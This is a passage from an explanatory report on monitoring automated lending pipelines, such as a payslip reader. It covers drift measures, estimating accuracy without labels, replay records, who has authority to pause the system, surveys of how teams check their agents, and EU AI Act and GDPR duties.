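where *b*ᵢ is the share of cases in band *i* in the reference period and *a*ᵢ is the share now. Suppose 30 per cent of applicants used to earn less than 2,000, 50 per cent earned between 2,000 and 4,000, and 20 per cent earned more. If the shares are now 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the index is about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 are minor and values above 0.25 are large.

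The index measures how much the incomes have changed but doesn't identify the cause. Wages may have risen, or the payslip reader may have started to read too high. The lender can narrow this down by making the same comparison at each step. If the scans and the incomes that applicants typed on their forms look the same as before, but the recorded incomes have risen, the payslip reader is probably causing the change. Similarly, Naveed and colleagues recommend looking at a system in layers because a fault that shows up in one layer may have started in another. None of the 94 sources they reviewed monitored an entire production system.

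Comparing averages can flag harmless changes and miss harmful ones. Suppose incomes average 3,000 with a standard deviation of 800, so the daily average of 10,000 payslips varies by about 8 by chance. A general pay rise of 2 per cent moves the average by 60 and sets off an alarm, even though the payslip reader is working correctly. If the payslip reader starts to overstate 1 per cent of incomes by 1,000, the average moves by only 10, which will probably go unnoticed because it is close to the chance variation.

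### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data that nobody has labelled. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a paper about testing models when the data have changed, describes one called importance weighting. The developer takes old cases with known answers and gives more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common.

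For example, suppose 10 per cent of the old payslips were faint. The reader got 90 per cent of the faint ones and 99.5 per cent of the clear ones right, so its overall accuracy was 98.55 per cent. If 30 per cent of this month's payslips are faint, each old faint payslip gets a weight of 3 (30/10) and each old clear one a weight of 0.78 (70/90). The estimated accuracy is then 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 99.5, or 96.65 per cent. The lender can therefore tell, without checking any new payslips by hand, that accuracy has probably fallen.

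The method assumes that the relationship between inputs and right answers has stayed the same. If a payroll company switches from printing monthly pay to printing four-weekly pay in the same box, a payslip that shows 2,400 now means a monthly income of 2,600 (2,400 × 13/12). The scans look the same as before, so the weights and the estimate don't change, even though every monthly income read from that company's payslips is now wrong.

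Other methods use the model's confidence. One of them, described in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023), sets a confidence threshold and counts every output below it as wrong. If 2 per cent of the labelled payslips were misread, the developer sets the threshold so that 2 per cent of them fall below it. If 5 per cent of new payslips then fall below it, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent. This works only if the model's confidence falls when it makes mistakes. If it misreads a smudged 2 as a 3 with high confidence, the estimate will be too low. Still other methods measure how often several models agree, but these fail when the models all make the same mistake.

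All such estimates need some assumption to replace the missing answers. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) notes that one earlier method requires the user to know roughly which features have changed, while another requires the overall distribution of correct answers, which for the lender would be the distribution of true incomes. The estimates are best used to decide when to do an extra audit, such as opening 300 payslips after a sudden fall in estimated accuracy. A steady estimate is a poor reason to stop auditing.

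### Replacing one component

A check is tuned to the errors of a particular component, so it can stop working when someone replaces that component with a better one. Suppose the old payslip reader misread 100 of 10,000 payslips a day, and a trained verifier caught 90 of those errors, partly because it had learned that the reader confused 2 and 3. A new reader misreads only 50 a day, but it makes different mistakes, such as picking up the employer's total cost instead of the salary, and the verifier catches only 20 of them. Undetected errors rise from 10 to 30 a day, even though the new reader makes half as many errors.

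Replacing one step can also break the next. If the new reader records yearly income, a calculator that expects monthly income will make every debt ratio 12 times too small. A threshold set for the old reader's confidence scores may not suit the new one, which may give 0.95 where the old one gave 0.8. After replacing any step, the lender should measure the detection and false-alarm rates again for that step and for the steps that use its output.

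Pan and colleagues found that, in practice, the instructions, surrounding software and tests that teams build for an agent come to depend on how one model behaves, and a newer model can break them. Some teams therefore keep the old model running beside the new one.

Comparing both versions of the payslip reader on the same stored inputs takes little work. If they disagree on 120 of 10,000 old payslips, the clerk has to open only those 120, and in each case at least one version is wrong. The comparison can't reveal cases where both versions make the same error, so the lender still needs a random audit.

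### Records good enough to replay a step

The comparison is possible only if the lender has kept the payslips. To replay a step later, someone needs:

- the input exactly as the step received it, which for the payslip reader means the scan
- the version of the component, with its settings and any written instructions
- the output and the result of its check
- whatever an outside service returned, such as a credit record
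- any change a person made, with their name and the time

Outside services need their own entry because their answers change. If an agent read a web page in March, rerunning it in October may test it on different content. A language model may also give a different answer to the same input, or its supplier may have withdrawn it. The stored output is therefore needed to show what happened, and new runs, where possible, can show how often it happens. If 20 reruns on the same scan give 2,600 eight times and 3,600 twelve times, the mistake is a recurring one.

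An agent's final answer is a particularly poor record of what the agent did. Naveed and colleagues point out that it can hide needless tool calls, invalid tool inputs, or an unsafe action that led to a correct answer.

Keeping all this takes storage and also creates a security risk, because someone could steal a file of every applicant's payslips. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69 per cent of the deployed agents retrieve confidential data. An organisation has to decide how long it might need to replay a case and delete records once that period has passed.

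### Someone who can stop it

An alarm is useless if nobody is allowed to act on it, as Robodebt showed. A named person needs the authority to pause the pipeline and reverse its decisions, and the software has to let them do so without asking a developer. That person also needs to know in advance when to act, because it is uncomfortable to decide on the spot to stop a profitable system over a few bad cases.

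The lender could set a written rule that automatic approvals stop if a random audit of 300 payslips finds seven or more misreadings. This rule would stop approvals needlessly in about 3 per cent of audits if the error rate is at its usual 1 per cent, and would stop them in about 96 per cent of audits if the rate has risen to 4 per cent. Stopping approvals does not address loans already granted, so the records must also let the lender find every application that the faulty version processed.

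Users' corrections need to reach the people who can fix the cause. When the clerk changes 3,600 to 2,600, the system should save both figures, the step and the reason, and someone should review these entries regularly. A single correction could be due to a smudge, but forty in a month that change a 3 to a 2, all on payslips from the same payroll company, point to a fault. A developer can fix it and test the fix on the stored scans.

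According to Naveed and colleagues, existing monitoring approaches largely automate observing a system, detecting problems and reporting them, while people still do much of the work of setting up the monitoring, investigating problems and responding to them.

### How organisations check their agents

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about agents in use or in a pilot, though many people skipped questions.

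| Method of checking | Share of the 31 who answered |
|---|---|
| Review by experts, operators or users | 74% |
| A language model as judge | 52% |
| Rules | 42% |

Respondents could choose more than one method, and 39 per cent combined a model judge with human review. With only 31 answers, the figure of 74 per cent is compatible with a true share of about 57 to 86 per cent. The researchers recruited largely through conferences, a course and their own networks, and they advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

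The low figure for rules is a little surprising, because they take the fewest resources to run of any check. The interviews suggest that rules can't capture what makes a good answer in work such as customer support or human resources. That is true of the final answer, but rules can still check many of the steps that lead to it, such as whether the agent opened the right customer's file.

Many teams limit the damage an agent can do instead of trying to catch every error. Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68 per cent said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One team gave its agent read-only access, so it could write a fault report for an engineer but couldn't change the live system.

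Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare results from users given different versions. *AlphaEval* (2026), which includes a survey of 27 companies with AI products, suggests that teams without such tasks struggle to tell whether an update helped. Seventeen of the companies had little confidence that updating a model improved their product, seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating it, and in 19 the developers did the testing as a side task.

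These surveys record which methods organisations use, but not how many errors the methods catch. In the research literature, the review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluate the approach or tool in a live system. A team that relies on human review therefore has little published evidence on how well it works in production, and the laboratory studies of people reviewing agents are not encouraging.

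### What EU law requires

No provision of EU law discussed here requires a report on each step. Most duties in the EU AI Act (2024) concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the Act would normally cover the lending pipeline. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, who use it in their work.

| Article | Main duty for high-risk systems |
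|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop the system |
| 26 | The deployer must give oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months |
| 72 | The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use |
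| 86 | The deployer must explain certain decisions to the people they affect |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs that help to identify risks and major modifications and to monitor the system. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. *Record-keeping*, a technical guide to the Act, notes that there is no specific guidance on what data other systems should record. One reader of the article might accept a log with only the application, the decision and the time, while another could argue that the log also needs the recorded income, because nobody can identify the risk of misread payslips without it.

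Articles 14 and 26 come closest to requiring the authority to act described above. The power to override an output would let the clerk reverse the approval, but the articles don't require the pipeline to show the clerk the income beside the payslip. Article 72 covers the most of a pipeline because it also requires the provider, where relevant, to analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. If one company supplies the payslip reader and another supplies a model that scores applicants, this analysis could cover an update to the reader that makes the model's scores less accurate.

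The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, including Articles 12, 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender could therefore keep an old pipeline outside these rules for years.

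Articles 72 and 86 have not been postponed. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of new laws, lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in some regulated products. But the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed, so it is unclear how much either article can require until those rules apply. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which includes a template, is not due until 2 September 2027.

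Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the deployer must explain the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a European consumer organisation, argues that the explanation should include the specific data used. That would show the recorded income to the person most likely to know it is wrong, but Article 86 does not mention the specific data.

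The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The information the credit agency gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the assessment had led to the refusal.

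The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of all the steps would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A lender that refused an applicant with debt payments of 1,040 could do this in one sentence: "We recorded your monthly income as 2,600, and we would have approved the loan if it had been at least 2,889."

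The ruling concerns what an organisation must tell the person affected, not whether it should keep step records. The lender would struggle to write that sentence without them. A separate part of the same GDPR article gives people the right to access their personal data, which lets the customer check that the data are correct. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.
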